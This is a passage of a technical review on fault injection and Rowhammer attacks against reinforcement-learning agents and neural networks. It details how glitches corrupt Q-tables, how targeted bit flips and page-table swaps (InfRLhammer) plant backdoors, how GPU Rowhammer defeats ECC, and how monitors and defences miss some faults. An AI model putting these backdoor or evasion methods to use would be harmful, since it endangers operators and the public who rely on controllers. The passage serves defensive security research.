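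One possible reason is that choosing between two phases takes a single comparison, so there is very little a glitch can disturb without crashing the whole program. A controller with four or eight phases would not have this protection. Slooff and colleagues also did not try clock glitches on this controller, although these were more repeatable on the grid. A crash is still an attack on availability, even if the operator is more likely to notice it than a badly chosen phase.

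Work on image classifiers suggests that attackers could gain more control over a network's output. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists 17 earlier studies of physical faults in neural networks. Fifteen aimed to cause wrong classifications, and two aimed to extract the model. In two of the 17 studies, a clock glitch made the chip leave a loop in the final layer too early, and the network then put every picture in the first category. A deep Q-network also ends by looping over its outputs, so a similar fault could plausibly force the agent to choose one particular action.

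Hommes and colleagues planted a backdoor that is triggered by a fault instead of by something in the picture. They first found a glitch that reliably set one intermediate number to a known value, then altered the model so that this value led to a category of their choice. On a real microcontroller, they showed that a single electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch could act as the trigger. When the number was set to the right value, the altered models chose the intended category for at least 95% of pictures. Screening inputs will not reveal the trigger because no input contains it. The attack requires both a dishonest supplier and someone close to the device, and it was tested on classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents.

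### Why robust Q-learning gave no protection

The robust agent deals with a different problem. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), by Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou, introduced the method for agents that train in one environment, such as a simulator, and then work in a slightly different one. Slooff and colleagues implemented it by changing the target in the update rule to

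r + γ R min V(s̃) + γ (1−R) V(s′)

V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s, and the minimum runs over every state s̃ in the table. R, set to 0.2 here, is the weight the agent gives to the worst case. The agent therefore learns as if its next move had a 20% chance of landing it in the worst state on the grid.

Robust training makes the policy more cautious, but it does not check whether the chip has calculated correctly. The robust agent reads its rewards and selects its actions with the same code as the standard agent, so the same glitches can affect it too. Glitches in the new update rule produced values from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁸, as well as infinity and NaN. If the next state has an infinite value, 80% of it is still infinite, so the error spreads as before.

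The minimum even gives errors a new way to spread. If every move in one state had a value of negative infinity, that state would be the worst on the grid, and every later update would use its value, wherever the agent was. In the standard agent, the error would reach only the states that lead there. But several cells would have to fail to produce such a state, and Slooff and colleagues did not measure whether errors spread faster with the minimum.

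*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) presents a method designed to withstand an attacker who can change a small fraction of the rewards to any value. It might help against the misread reward of 2.123, since it does not depend on whether the chip or a network message caused the error. But it assumes that the agent can sample every combination of state and action at will, which a controller at a working junction cannot do. It also addresses only corrupted rewards, so it offers no obvious defence against a fault in the table itself.

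### Three copies and a vote

The resilient agent uses triple modular redundancy, an old engineering technique. The chip stores three copies of the table and calculates each update three times. To act, the agent looks up a move in each copy and takes the majority choice. After each update, it compares the three versions of the changed cell and overwrites any version that differs from the other two. This removes an infinity in one copy before it can spread.

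Slooff and colleagues tested this on the traffic controller by glitching 200 updates on the real chip. In 72 cases the glitch caused an error in the table, and the vote corrected all of them. In the other 128 cases (64%), the device halted. In this test, the attacker could no longer corrupt what the controller learned, but could still stop it from working.

The firmware recorded errors but not their size, so it's unclear how many of the 72 were infinities. The glitches also hit only the update, never the vote. Slooff and colleagues restored the table after every crash, so they did not measure traffic in this test. In another test, on the grid, they trained the resilient agent 21,150 times with a glitch in every update. The protection was good but incomplete, as the final table differed from the correct one in 58 runs and contained infinite values in 6 of them.

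One weakness of the design is that the agent reads the reward only once and uses it for all three copies. If the chip misreads it as 2.123, each copy gains the same error of 1.49, so the copies still match and the vote doesn't detect the error. Slooff and colleagues inferred this from the code and did not test it on the chip. Reading the reward separately for each copy would make the error easier to catch, though a glitch could still affect more than one reading.

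The voting code also has no backup. Some glitches made it reset a correct cell to zero in all three copies, so the agent had to relearn the value. At inference, voltage glitches could still change the chosen move on the grid, but they did so less consistently than in the standard agent and crashed the chip more often. Clock glitches mostly failed. An attacker who corrupts two copies during the same update might defeat the vote, but no experiment tested this.

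The protection requires little extra memory or time on a device this small. The table grows from 256 to 768 bytes, the program grows by 6.6%, and choosing a move takes 2.7 times as long. Slooff and colleagues tested the technique only on tables. A deep agent would have to store three copies of its network and run each one. For the 340-weight network, three runs would take about 13 milliseconds on this microcontroller, which is negligible when decisions are five seconds apart. The overhead would not be negligible for a policy with billions of weights.

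### Rejecting impossible values

Infinity and NaN do the most lasting damage. Slooff and colleagues propose a check that prevents them from being stored, but did not evaluate it. It would have stopped the infinity that jammed the simulated junction, unless a glitch had disabled the check as well.

The check could also reject finite but implausible numbers. *ATTNChecker* (2024), a method for catching hardware errors during language model training, looks for nearly infinite values as well as infinity and NaN. In reinforcement learning, if rewards are at most r_max in size, correct Q-values are at most r_max / (1−γ) in size. At the junction, where γ is 0.99, that limit is 100 times the largest possible reward. In the grid game, rewards can only be 0 or 1, so the agent could reject any other value, such as 2.123.

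A range check would not detect errors of a plausible size, and many of the finite errors at the junction were close to the correct value. Later learning removes these errors most easily, so a range check and continued learning would complement each other.

A glitch can also make the processor skip a security check. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes this problem in a processor design that checks every memory access against permitted limits. A well-timed fault bypasses the check, and the access goes ahead. Repeating a check at different moments makes the attack harder, because the attacker must succeed more than once in a row.

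### Beyond one chip and one program

All of these results for reinforcement learning agents come from one type of microcontroller and from code that Slooff and colleagues wrote, apart from a public neural network library. Some of the findings depend on details of that code. For instance, if the comparison started with a different move, a NaN would do its worst damage elsewhere. A different chip would need different glitches. How infinity and NaN behave in the update rule is much more general, since nearly all processors follow the same floating-point standard.

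Glitches do work on other hardware. *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023) reports that electromagnetic pulses and lasers made a common 32-bit microcontroller skip instructions while it ran neural networks. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, a far more powerful Nvidia chip of a kind used in autonomous machines. The attack broke into the chip's start-up code rather than a neural network. Nvidia reproduced the experiments and confirmed that earlier chips were also vulnerable, and a software update could not easily fix the problem. A more powerful chip is therefore not necessarily safe, though neither study tested glitches on a deep reinforcement learning agent running on one.

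In a test closer to real control software, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, glitched the fail-safe code of PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, on a real microcontroller board. This code follows fixed rules and involves no learning. For example, it makes a drone fly home when it loses its radio link. Successful glitches most often made the code choose no action, although many attempts reset the chip instead. As in the junction experiments, the board signalled when to glitch, and the researchers had removed part of the surrounding software.

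Hsiao and colleagues then simulated the flights, forcing the fail-safe code to choose no action. When the drone lost its radio link or its battery ran critically low, it hovered instead of returning home. When the battery was almost empty, it still landed, apparently because another part of the autopilot gave landing a higher priority.

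## How far does a policy change when bits of its stored weights flip?

When a bit flips in a stored weight, every later decision uses the corrupted value until something overwrites it. A glitch, by contrast, disturbs a single calculation, and a frozen policy works normally again at the next decision. Most of these bit flips make no visible difference to what the agent does, but a few can change its behaviour completely.

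### The same weight with different bits flipped

Neural network libraries usually store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, set out the format. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold an exponent e and 23 bits hold a fraction m. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2²³)

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers instead, where the highest bit counts as −128.

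| Stored weight | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, floating point | Sign | −0.75 |
| 0.75, floating point | Highest exponent bit | About 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.75, floating point | Second-highest exponent bit | About 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.75, floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 0.75, floating point | Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| 0.75, floating point | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.75000006 |
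| 5, 8-bit integer | Highest bit | −123 |
| 5, 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 4 |

Only one of the 32 bits, the highest exponent bit, turns 0.75 into an enormous number when flipped. The same is true of any weight smaller than 1, because that bit is always 0 for these weights. Flipping it turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN, and shrinks a weight of 2 or more almost to zero.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the error a bit flip can cause. If each integer step represents 0.15, flipping the top bit of 5 gives −123, which changes the weight from 0.75 to −18.45. This error is large, but far smaller than the roughly 10³⁸ possible with 32-bit floating-point weights.

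Whether the agent acts differently also depends on what it is observing. Suppose the last layer of a junction controller receives two numbers, h₁ and h₂, from the layer before and computes

Q(phase 1) = 0.75 h₁ + 0.5 h₂

Q(phase 2) = 0.25 h₁ + 0.6 h₂

With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, the scores are 1.25 and 0.85, so the controller picks phase 1. If the sign of the 0.75 weight flips, the first score falls to −0.25 and the controller picks phase 2. The table shows the choice in this and two other traffic states.

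| h₁, h₂ | Original choice | After the sign flip | After the highest exponent bit flips | After the lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Phase 1 | **Phase 2** | Phase 1 | Phase 1 |
| 0.2, 1.5 | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | **Phase 1** | Phase 2 |
| 0, 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | Phase 2 |

The huge weight makes the controller choose phase 1 whenever h₁ is above zero. This changes nothing in the first state, where the controller already chose phase 1. In the third state, h₁ is zero, so no finite value of the weight can affect the choice. An operator who tested the controller on one or two traffic states could easily miss either fault.

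An actor network outputs probabilities, so it shifts more gradually. If it applied the usual softmax formula to these scores, the sign flip would cut the probability of choosing phase 1 in the first state from 60% to 25%.

### Random errors in navigation policies

Radiation, manufacturing defects and low supply voltage can also cause memory errors without an attacker. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, simulated such errors in reinforcement learning agents on two tasks. In one, an agent crossed a grid with obstacles, using either a table of Q-values or a neural network. In the other, a deep Q-network flew a simulated drone through indoor spaces, using a camera image to choose among 25 actions. They scored the drone by how far it flew before a collision.

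The experiments varied the bit error rate, the fraction of stored bits that are wrong. Some bits flipped once, and others stayed stuck at 0 or 1.

On the grid, flips early in training did little harm at low error rates, because the agent had time to relearn. Later flips at higher rates did much more damage. The table needed about twice as many episodes to recover as the neural network. In a few runs, a small number of flips improved the final policy, perhaps because the noise made the agent explore more.

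Training tolerated up to 0.7% of bits stuck at 0, but visibly failed when 0.2% were stuck at 1. The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 1 was more likely to be wrong, and it tended to make a small weight large. An error rate of 0.2% means about five wrong bits in a network of 340 eight-bit weights, but 16,000 in a network of a million such weights, far more than an attacker could expect to flip one by one.

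After training, the grid agent no longer corrected its weights. An error that affected only one move had almost no effect on the agent's success, since later moves made up for it, but one that stayed in memory did much more harm.

In the drone experiments, a wrong bit in the camera image affected one frame and did little damage. Temporary errors did more harm in weights than in the network's intermediate results, because the network uses each weight many times. The last layer, which directly decides the action, was the most sensitive. Later processing steps often discarded wrong values from the first two layers.

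The number format also affected resilience to bit flips. Wan and colleagues tested three 16-bit formats that divide the bits differently between whole numbers and fractions. Flipping the highest whole-number bit changes a weight by 8 in the format with four such bits and by 512 in the format with ten. The format with four was consistently the most resilient, and its range still covered the weights the network used.

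### Limiting the damage from random errors

Wan and colleagues proposed one remedy for training and one for inference. During training, the system watches for a sudden fall in reward and responds by making the agent explore more. The new exploration rate is

new rate = old rate + α × min(f(r), f(r) × f(t))

Here f(r) is the fall in reward as a share of the maximum, and f(t) compares the current episode with the number the agent normally needs to settle. The coefficient α was 0.8 for the table and 0.4 for the network, so if reward falls by half the maximum after the agent has settled, the network's exploration rate rises by 0.2. With this adjustment, nearly all one-off flips in the first 800 episodes became harmless.

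The method would be riskier at a working junction. Extra exploration means more random signal phases, so an attacker who repeatedly lowered the reward could make the repair itself delay traffic.

The check for inference uses the range of weights recorded in each layer after training, plus a 10% margin. The device skips any calculation that involves a weight outside this range. With errors present, the check doubled the grid agent's success rate and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%. It added less than 3% to the running time.

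A follow-up considered federated learning, in which several agents train separately and a server combines their parameters. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, simulated 12 agents on grids and groups of drones in flight, all using neural networks. After each round, agent i receives

θᵢ(new) = α θᵢ + β × (sum of the other agents' θ), with β = (1 − α)/(n − 1)

where θᵢ is agent i's parameters and n is the number of agents. As training proceeds, α and β both approach 1/n. An error of 6 in one agent's copy of a weight then shrinks to 0.5 when the server averages 12 copies, whereas an error in the server's result can reach agents undiluted. In the experiments, errors at the server did more damage than errors at an agent, and groups withstood errors better than a single agent did. Averaging offers little protection against the worst floating-point flip, though, because 2.55 × 10³⁸ divided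 by 12 is still about 2 × 10³⁷.

The server regularly saves a copy of the weights. If an agent's reward falls by more than 25% for a set number of episodes, the system restores a saved copy to that agent, or to the server if more than half of the agents show this drop. With this protection, grid agents kept a success rate above 96% and drones flew more than 712 metres. At inference, the range check increased the success rate by a factor of 3.3 and flight distance by a factor of 1.4, with less than 2.7% overhead.

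Wan and colleagues also estimated how much flight distance a drone loses when it carries three sets of computing hardware for protection. Compared with their own method, the added weight and power use cut flight distance by 9.3% on a larger drone and 87.8% on a small DJI Spark. The majority vote that Slooff and colleagues tested at the junction avoids this loss because it needs only one chip.

These checks suit random errors, which often produce very large weights or visibly lower reward. A sign flip produces neither if the layer already has positive and negative weights of similar size and the flip changes the policy's output for only certain observations.

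### Choosing which bits to flip

Galil and colleagues flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers, and many showed no consistent loss of accuracy even after 100,000 flips. But flipping two chosen sign bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, by 99.8%. They chose the bits by looking for large weights in early layers, without running any test images through the network.

That preference for early layers seems to conflict with the drone results, but the two findings come from different kinds of network and different ways of selecting bits. In one small classifier, a single chosen flip in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 93.9%, while a flip in the last ten reduced it by only 0.01%. For the drone, Wan and colleagues flipped random bits at a fixed error rate, which puts more flips into layers with more weights. The drone's most fragile layer under random errors may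 therefore not be the best target for an attacker who can choose bits.

A more precise search uses the gradient, which also guides training. The attacker defines a loss that is small when the network behaves as they want, and the gradient measures how quickly this loss changes with each weight. If the gradient for a weight is 0.5, changing that weight from 0.75 to −0.75 should reduce the loss by about 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the attacker tries the most promising flips on a copy of the network, keeps the best one and repeats the search.

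*DeepHammer* (2020) combined a targeted search with real Rowhammer flips to destroy the accuracy of image classifiers with small-integer weights. Later attacks planted backdoors instead. Hommes and colleagues note that most of these also target integer weights and typically need up to about 100 flips. Li, Meng and colleagues report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that a single flip can be enough in a floating-point classifier.

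Bit-flip attacks designed for classifiers do not always work on systems that act in several steps. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents built on six language models. They assumed that the attacker knew every parameter and could flip any chosen bit. When the user's request contained a trigger word, their method produced the attacker's preferred recommendation 92.6% to 99.2% of the time, while an earlier method for classifiers did so 0% to 55.6% of the time.

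A second version of the attack changed which online service the agent used but not its final recommendation. A monitor that checks only the final result would miss the change, and one that tracks only a controller's total reward could have the same weakness.

### InfRLhammer

Vyas's thesis applies targeted bit flips to deep reinforcement learning. Its InfRLhammer attack changes where the processor reads a policy's weights from, without changing the weights themselves. The idea comes from *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack on image classifiers.

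A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations. Suppose an entry in the table points to frame 9, or 1001 in binary. If a bit flip changes this to 1101, the processor reads frame 13 instead. If frame 13 holds another part of the same network, the program uses those weights in place of the correct ones.

The attacker prepares the swap in three steps:

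1. Rank blocks of weights by influence. The attacker uses a small set of ordinary observations and the loss L = CE(π(s), y) + CE(π(s̃), y_t). CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the desired action. The first term asks for the normal action y in an ordinary observation s. The second asks for the attacker's action y_t when the same observation contains the trigger, written s̃. The blocks with the largest gradients become the targets.
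2. Find replacements. The attacker calculates what each target block should ideally contain, then looks for the most similar block already in the network.
3. Optimise the trigger. The attacker adjusts the pixels of a small image patch until the altered policy responds to it, while keeping their values within the range the game allows.

Vyas tested this on pretrained PPO agents playing four Atari games.

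| Game | Score without the trigger, relative to a clean agent | Loss of score with the trigger | Attacker's action chosen with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 91.0% | 92.9% | 68.7% |
| Breakout | 99.2% | 98.1% | 41.6% |
| Qbert | 79.5% | 77.5% | 64.8% |
| Space Invaders | 82.4% | 91.1% | 76.9% |

The agent chose the attacker's action in 42% to 77% of triggered cases, which is fairly weak control. In Breakout, an agent choosing at random among the four actions would pick it 25% of the time. For an agent, the loss of score matters more than how often it takes the attacker's action, as Vyas also argues. The attacked agent lost nearly all of its Breakout score while taking that action less than half the time.

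The attack was less successful at staying hidden. Even without the trigger, the altered agents lost about a fifth of their normal score in Qbert and almost as much in Space Invaders. An operator who tracked performance might well notice the drop.

The results also lack a comparison with a clean agent shown the same trigger, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the altered weights. Vyas's definition of a backdoor requires the trigger to have little effect on a clean policy. The trigger is small, so a large effect on a clean agent is unlikely. But in Pong, performance changed by about 7% when Vyas made the patch more than eight pixels across, possibly because it covered part of the agent's paddle.

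### Contradictions in the scores

The third column of the table shows what the thesis calls the attack effectiveness rate. The thesis defines this as the drop in total score when the trigger appears, so a high value means a damaging attack. But the caption of the results table labels lower values as better, and the discussion treats a high value in Pong as a sign that the agent keeps its normal behaviour.

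*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), a published companion paper, settles the meaning of the measure. It uses the same definition and states that a higher rate means a greater loss of performance. The Pong figure is also consistent with this reading. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from 21 to −18 would be 39 of 42 points, or 92.9%, though the thesis does not show its calculation.

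The companion paper covers two other attacks from the thesis but not InfRLhammer, so it cannot confirm its results. It does change the comparison with TrojDRL, which the thesis uses as a baseline along with BadRL, another training-time backdoor attack. The table shows how much the score drops when the trigger is present.

| Game | InfRLhammer | BadRL | TrojDRL in the thesis | TrojDRL in the companion paper |
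|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 92.86% | 100% | 87.75% | 87.75% |
| Breakout | 98.08% | 95.43% | 3.13% | 53.13% |
| Qbert | 77.47% | 74.36% | 5.35% | 75.35% |
| Space Invaders | 91.08% | 95.68% | 32.63% | 72.63% |

In Breakout and Qbert, the thesis figures look like the published ones with the first digit missing. If the published figures are correct, InfRLhammer's large advantage over TrojDRL in Qbert shrinks to about two percentage points. InfRLhammer also does less damage than BadRL in Pong and Space Invaders, although the thesis claims a significant advantage over both baselines in Space Invaders.

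Other results also changed between the two documents. For InfrectroRL, an attack that edits the model file directly, the thesis reports that the agent chose the attacker's action 40% of the time in Breakout, while Vyas and colleagues report 99.86%. Neither document explains the difference, so small differences in these attacks' reported results are poor evidence that one attack is stronger.

### Does it survive SHINE and BIRD?

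SHINE and BIRD are defences against backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. Both try to identify the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Vyas saved the altered policies and applied each defence to them. The table gives the average game scores afterwards.

| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfRLhammer after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfRLhammer after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.7 | 20.0 | −19.3 |
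| Breakout | 330 | 35 | 275 | 18.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 142 | 548 | 262.5 |

Both defences largely restored the agents attacked by TrojDRL, but those attacked by InfRLhammer still played badly. The discussion in the thesis gives scores after SHINE that differ from those in the table, including 8 in Breakout and 40 in Space Invaders. The table is probably the better source, because the scores in the discussion match the preceding chapter's figures for InfrectroRL, and the passage uses that attack's name in places. Both sets of scores support the same conclusion.

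The practical importance of this result is less clear. A real change to the page table lasts only while the program keeps that area of memory. If the operator restarts the program, the computer builds a new page table and loads the weights from the original file, which the attack has not changed. Restarting could therefore remove a fault that SHINE and BIRD missed, at least until the attacker repeated the attack. An operator who applied either defence to the stored file would find no backdoor to remove.

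### From simulated flips to real memory

Vyas assumed that an attacker who knew the parameters could make the chosen swaps, and acknowledges that the experiments flipped no bits in a physical memory chip.

The simulation may give the attacker too much precision. It divides the policy into blocks of, for example, 128 weights, or 512 bytes at four bytes per weight. A standard memory page holds 4,096 bytes, so a real page-table flip would probably swap eight blocks at once. A single flip can also reach only frames whose number differs by one bit, and the best replacement may not be among them. The thesis limits the number of address changes during its search but does not report how many each attack used.

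The timing of the swap is also unclear. In places, the thesis describes it as happening when the trigger appears, which would require the attacker to cause exact memory faults mid-game. A swap that stays in place would be easier to arrange and would explain the lower scores when the trigger is absent, although chance differences between games may also contribute.

Research on real chips suggests that unwanted flips would cause further problems. Roy and Wang (*ROBBIN*, 2026) found that backdoors not designed for a particular chip worked unreliably, because Rowhammer also flipped bits the attacker had not chosen. They instead designed the backdoor around all the flips that each chip would produce. On three ordinary memory chips, the classifiers then put close to 90% of triggered pictures in the attacker's category, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%. *BridgeHammer* (2026) also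 maps a chip's flips before designing the backdoor. Both studies attacked image classifiers and changed weights directly.

An attacker could try the same approach against a policy network, but unwanted flips in a page table may be harder to use because they could point the program to unrelated data or crash it. A very small agent, such as the 340-weight network of Slooff and colleagues, would fit within one page, leaving no other page of weights to swap in. Most microcontrollers have no page table. InfRLhammer is therefore more relevant to larger policies on servers and powerful edge computers, while small policies remain exposed to direct changes in their weights.

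### Watching the neurons

An operator can also look for unusual activity inside the network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this on a PPO agent that had to cross a simulated maze without stepping in lava. During training, they planted a backdoor that made the agent walk into lava when nearby lava squares formed a cross. The trigger used ordinary parts of the maze, so a filter for strange objects would probably miss it.

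They ran the agent through 10,000 episodes without the trigger and recorded the outputs of 64 neurons. The best detector treated the middle 96% of each neuron's values as its normal range and raised an alarm if the number of neurons outside their ranges passed a threshold. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

At that false-alarm rate, if one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the operator would see about 30 false alarms for each real one. Vyas and colleagues also chose the best of nine detectors, each with 80 possible thresholds, by testing them on the actual trigger. A defender who had never seen the trigger could set a false-alarm rate from normal data but would not know how many attacks the detector missed.

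Whether neuron monitoring detects a flipped weight may depend on the weight's layer. In the junction example, changing 0.75 to −0.75 alters the final score but leaves h₁ and h₂ unchanged, so a detector that monitored only those two values would miss the flip. A flip in an earlier layer would change the activations of later neurons and might raise an alarm even without a trigger. Vyas suggests using neuron monitoring against InfRLhammer but reports no test of the combination.

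## Can someone who shares a cloud machine cause such faults?

Someone who shares a cloud machine can cause such faults on some graphics cards. Vyas only simulated the bit flips in InfRLhammer, but since July 2025 researchers have flipped bits in the memory of real graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks. Their programs ran with an ordinary user's permissions. They attacked image classifiers, encryption keys, language model weights and the host computer itself, but no reinforcement learning agents.

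### How repeated access flips a bit

Working memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read anything, the memory chip must activate a whole row, which makes a little charge leak from the neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row often enough, a cell next to it loses so much charge that its bit changes. The operating system can't prevent this with permissions, because the program accesses only its own memory.

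Charge also leaks without an attacker, so the hardware regularly refreshes every row to restore the charge. In GDDR6, the graphics memory in most of these experiments, each row is refreshed every 32 milliseconds, and an attack has to succeed before the next refresh. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues found that the first flips typically took about 11,000 activations. They cite 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory. Newer chips pack smaller cells more tightly, so fewer activations are enough to disturb them.

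Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to overload it. Intel's blog post *Rowhammer*, on the lessons of a decade of research, warns against treating any single protection as complete.

ECC works differently. It lets the flip happen, then uses extra stored bits to find and repair it. The simplest code of this kind stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

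- After one flip, memory might hold 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the hardware restores it.
- After two flips, 0011 is equally close to both patterns. The hardware can report an error but can't repair it.
- After three flips, 0111 looks like 1111 with one error. The hardware "corrects" it to 1111, and the program gets a wrong value without any warning.

Real GPUs use a much more compact code, which adds about one byte for every 16 bytes of data, but it has the same weakness. The code still takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so many owners leave it off.

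### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with ECC off. They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip lowered accuracy by 56% to 80% in each of five image classifiers. It hit the highest exponent bit of a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number, which would, for example, turn a weight of 0.75 into 49,152.

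Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. In these attacks, a bit flip redirects one of the attacker's own addresses to a page table, which the attacker can then rewrite to reach anything in the GPU's memory. The flip in InfRLhammer's simulation instead sends the victim's program to the wrong memory.

Hu and colleagues went further and used the GPU to read and write the host computer's main memory. They found bit flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested, but on none of the eight cards from Nvidia's next generation, Ada. Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, found over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and took control of the host. Both attacks reached the host only when its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access.

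In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to write and the graphics driver trusted. In another experiment, they changed one branch in a mathematics library held in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from up to 80% to 0%. Checking the weights would not have detected the change because the weights stayed intact.

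All of these attacks needed ECC to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that disturbs the memory far more intensely and also works with ECC on.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One A6000 | 16 | Image classifiers ruined by one flip |
| GDDRHammer | 16 A6000s | 1,032 on average | Access to all host memory, IOMMU off |
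| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 on the A6000 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 72,000 to 377,000 | Control of the host, ECC on |

The flip rates come from different search methods and individual cards, so small differences between them mean little, but GPUThor's lead is too large for those factors to explain. On the A6000 with ECC off, it cut the time for a complete takeover from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

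### What happened with ECC on

With so many flips, some land in the same 16-byte block, where ECC can no longer repair them. Across their four cards, Lin and colleagues counted 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of those with three. Because ECC was off during these tests, the counts estimate the errors it would have faced but don't show how it performs.

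To test that, the team switched on ECC in the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. Over about four days, the team caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, roughly one an hour. They also caused one triple flip, which ECC mistook for a single-bit error and tried to correct by flipping a fourth bit. They estimate that the A5000 would suffer an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

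Some press reports differ from the paper. CyberInsider (2026) reports one crash every two hours on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that ECC was on when the 387 double flips occurred and when the attack took over all four cards. In the paper, only the A6000 ran with ECC on.

Lin and colleagues spent four days finding suitable errors to take over that machine, though the final step took less than two minutes. The triple flip gave them control of the host even with the IOMMU on, because the card kept running normally. They could also use 26 of the 94 detected errors. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all programs after such an error, which gives the attacker just enough time to use the corrupted page table. This second method requires the IOMMU to be off. Both methods assume that nobody else is using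 the card, since this keeps its memory layout predictable.

### Which cards are at risk, and Nvidia's advice

All the confirmed flips are on cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor tried the same methods on other rented cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, and found no flips. It tested only one gigabyte of memory on each, so a different method or a longer search might still find some.

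The biggest gap concerns the large data-centre cards. Most of these use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The A30 has an early version, but Lin and colleagues leave newer versions, and the GDDR7 memory in recent graphics cards, to future work. They argue from the error-correcting code (ECC) that triple flips would also get past it on an A100, a widely used data-centre card, but they report no flips on an A100.

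In July 2025, Nvidia recommended ECC as the main defence, but it changed this advice in a security notice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, Nvidia now advises owners to keep ECC on but not to treat it as a complete defence. It also advises them to enable the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, and Nvidia recommends its data-centre products where security matters most.

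According to OSG, Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is consistent with the attack that used detected errors, but less so with GPUBreach and the triple flip, which both succeeded with the IOMMU on.

### What a policy on a shared card would face

A tenant can attack a policy this way only if both run on the same vulnerable card. Some cloud services let customers take turns on one GPU. GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues, found two providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. An operator who rents a whole card doesn't share it with other customers, but a malicious software package on the same machine could still launch the attack.

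With ECC on, a crash is by far the most likely harm. One uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program, and a cloud machine can take up to 20 minutes to recover. A junction controller that acts every five seconds would miss up to 240 decisions in that time. If the attacker started again after every recovery and caused one error per hour of attack, and each repair took 18 minutes, the card would be out of service about 23% of the time. At the error rate estimated for the A5000, it would be out of service about 47% of the time.

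A persistent attacker would be easy to detect, however. Every crash also ends the attacker's own program, and after nine such errors in one section of memory the card reports itself as faulty. Reaching that point on the A6000 took 18 hours. The operator can also prepare for crashes. A traffic signal can fall back on a fixed timetable, but a drone that depends on the cloud needs a safe way to fly without it. An agent still learning would lose everything it had learned since its last saved copy.

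Silent changes to the weights are much less likely while ECC is on. In the A6000 experiment, there was one silent error for every 94 that would have crashed the card. With ECC off, every flip is silent, and the risk depends heavily on the size of the policy. The GPUThor results allow a rough estimate if we assume that vulnerable bits are spread evenly:

| Policy, at four bytes per weight | Vulnerable bits, A4000 | Vulnerable bits, A5000 |
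|---|---|---|
| 340 weights | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 1 million weights | 270 | 1,400 |

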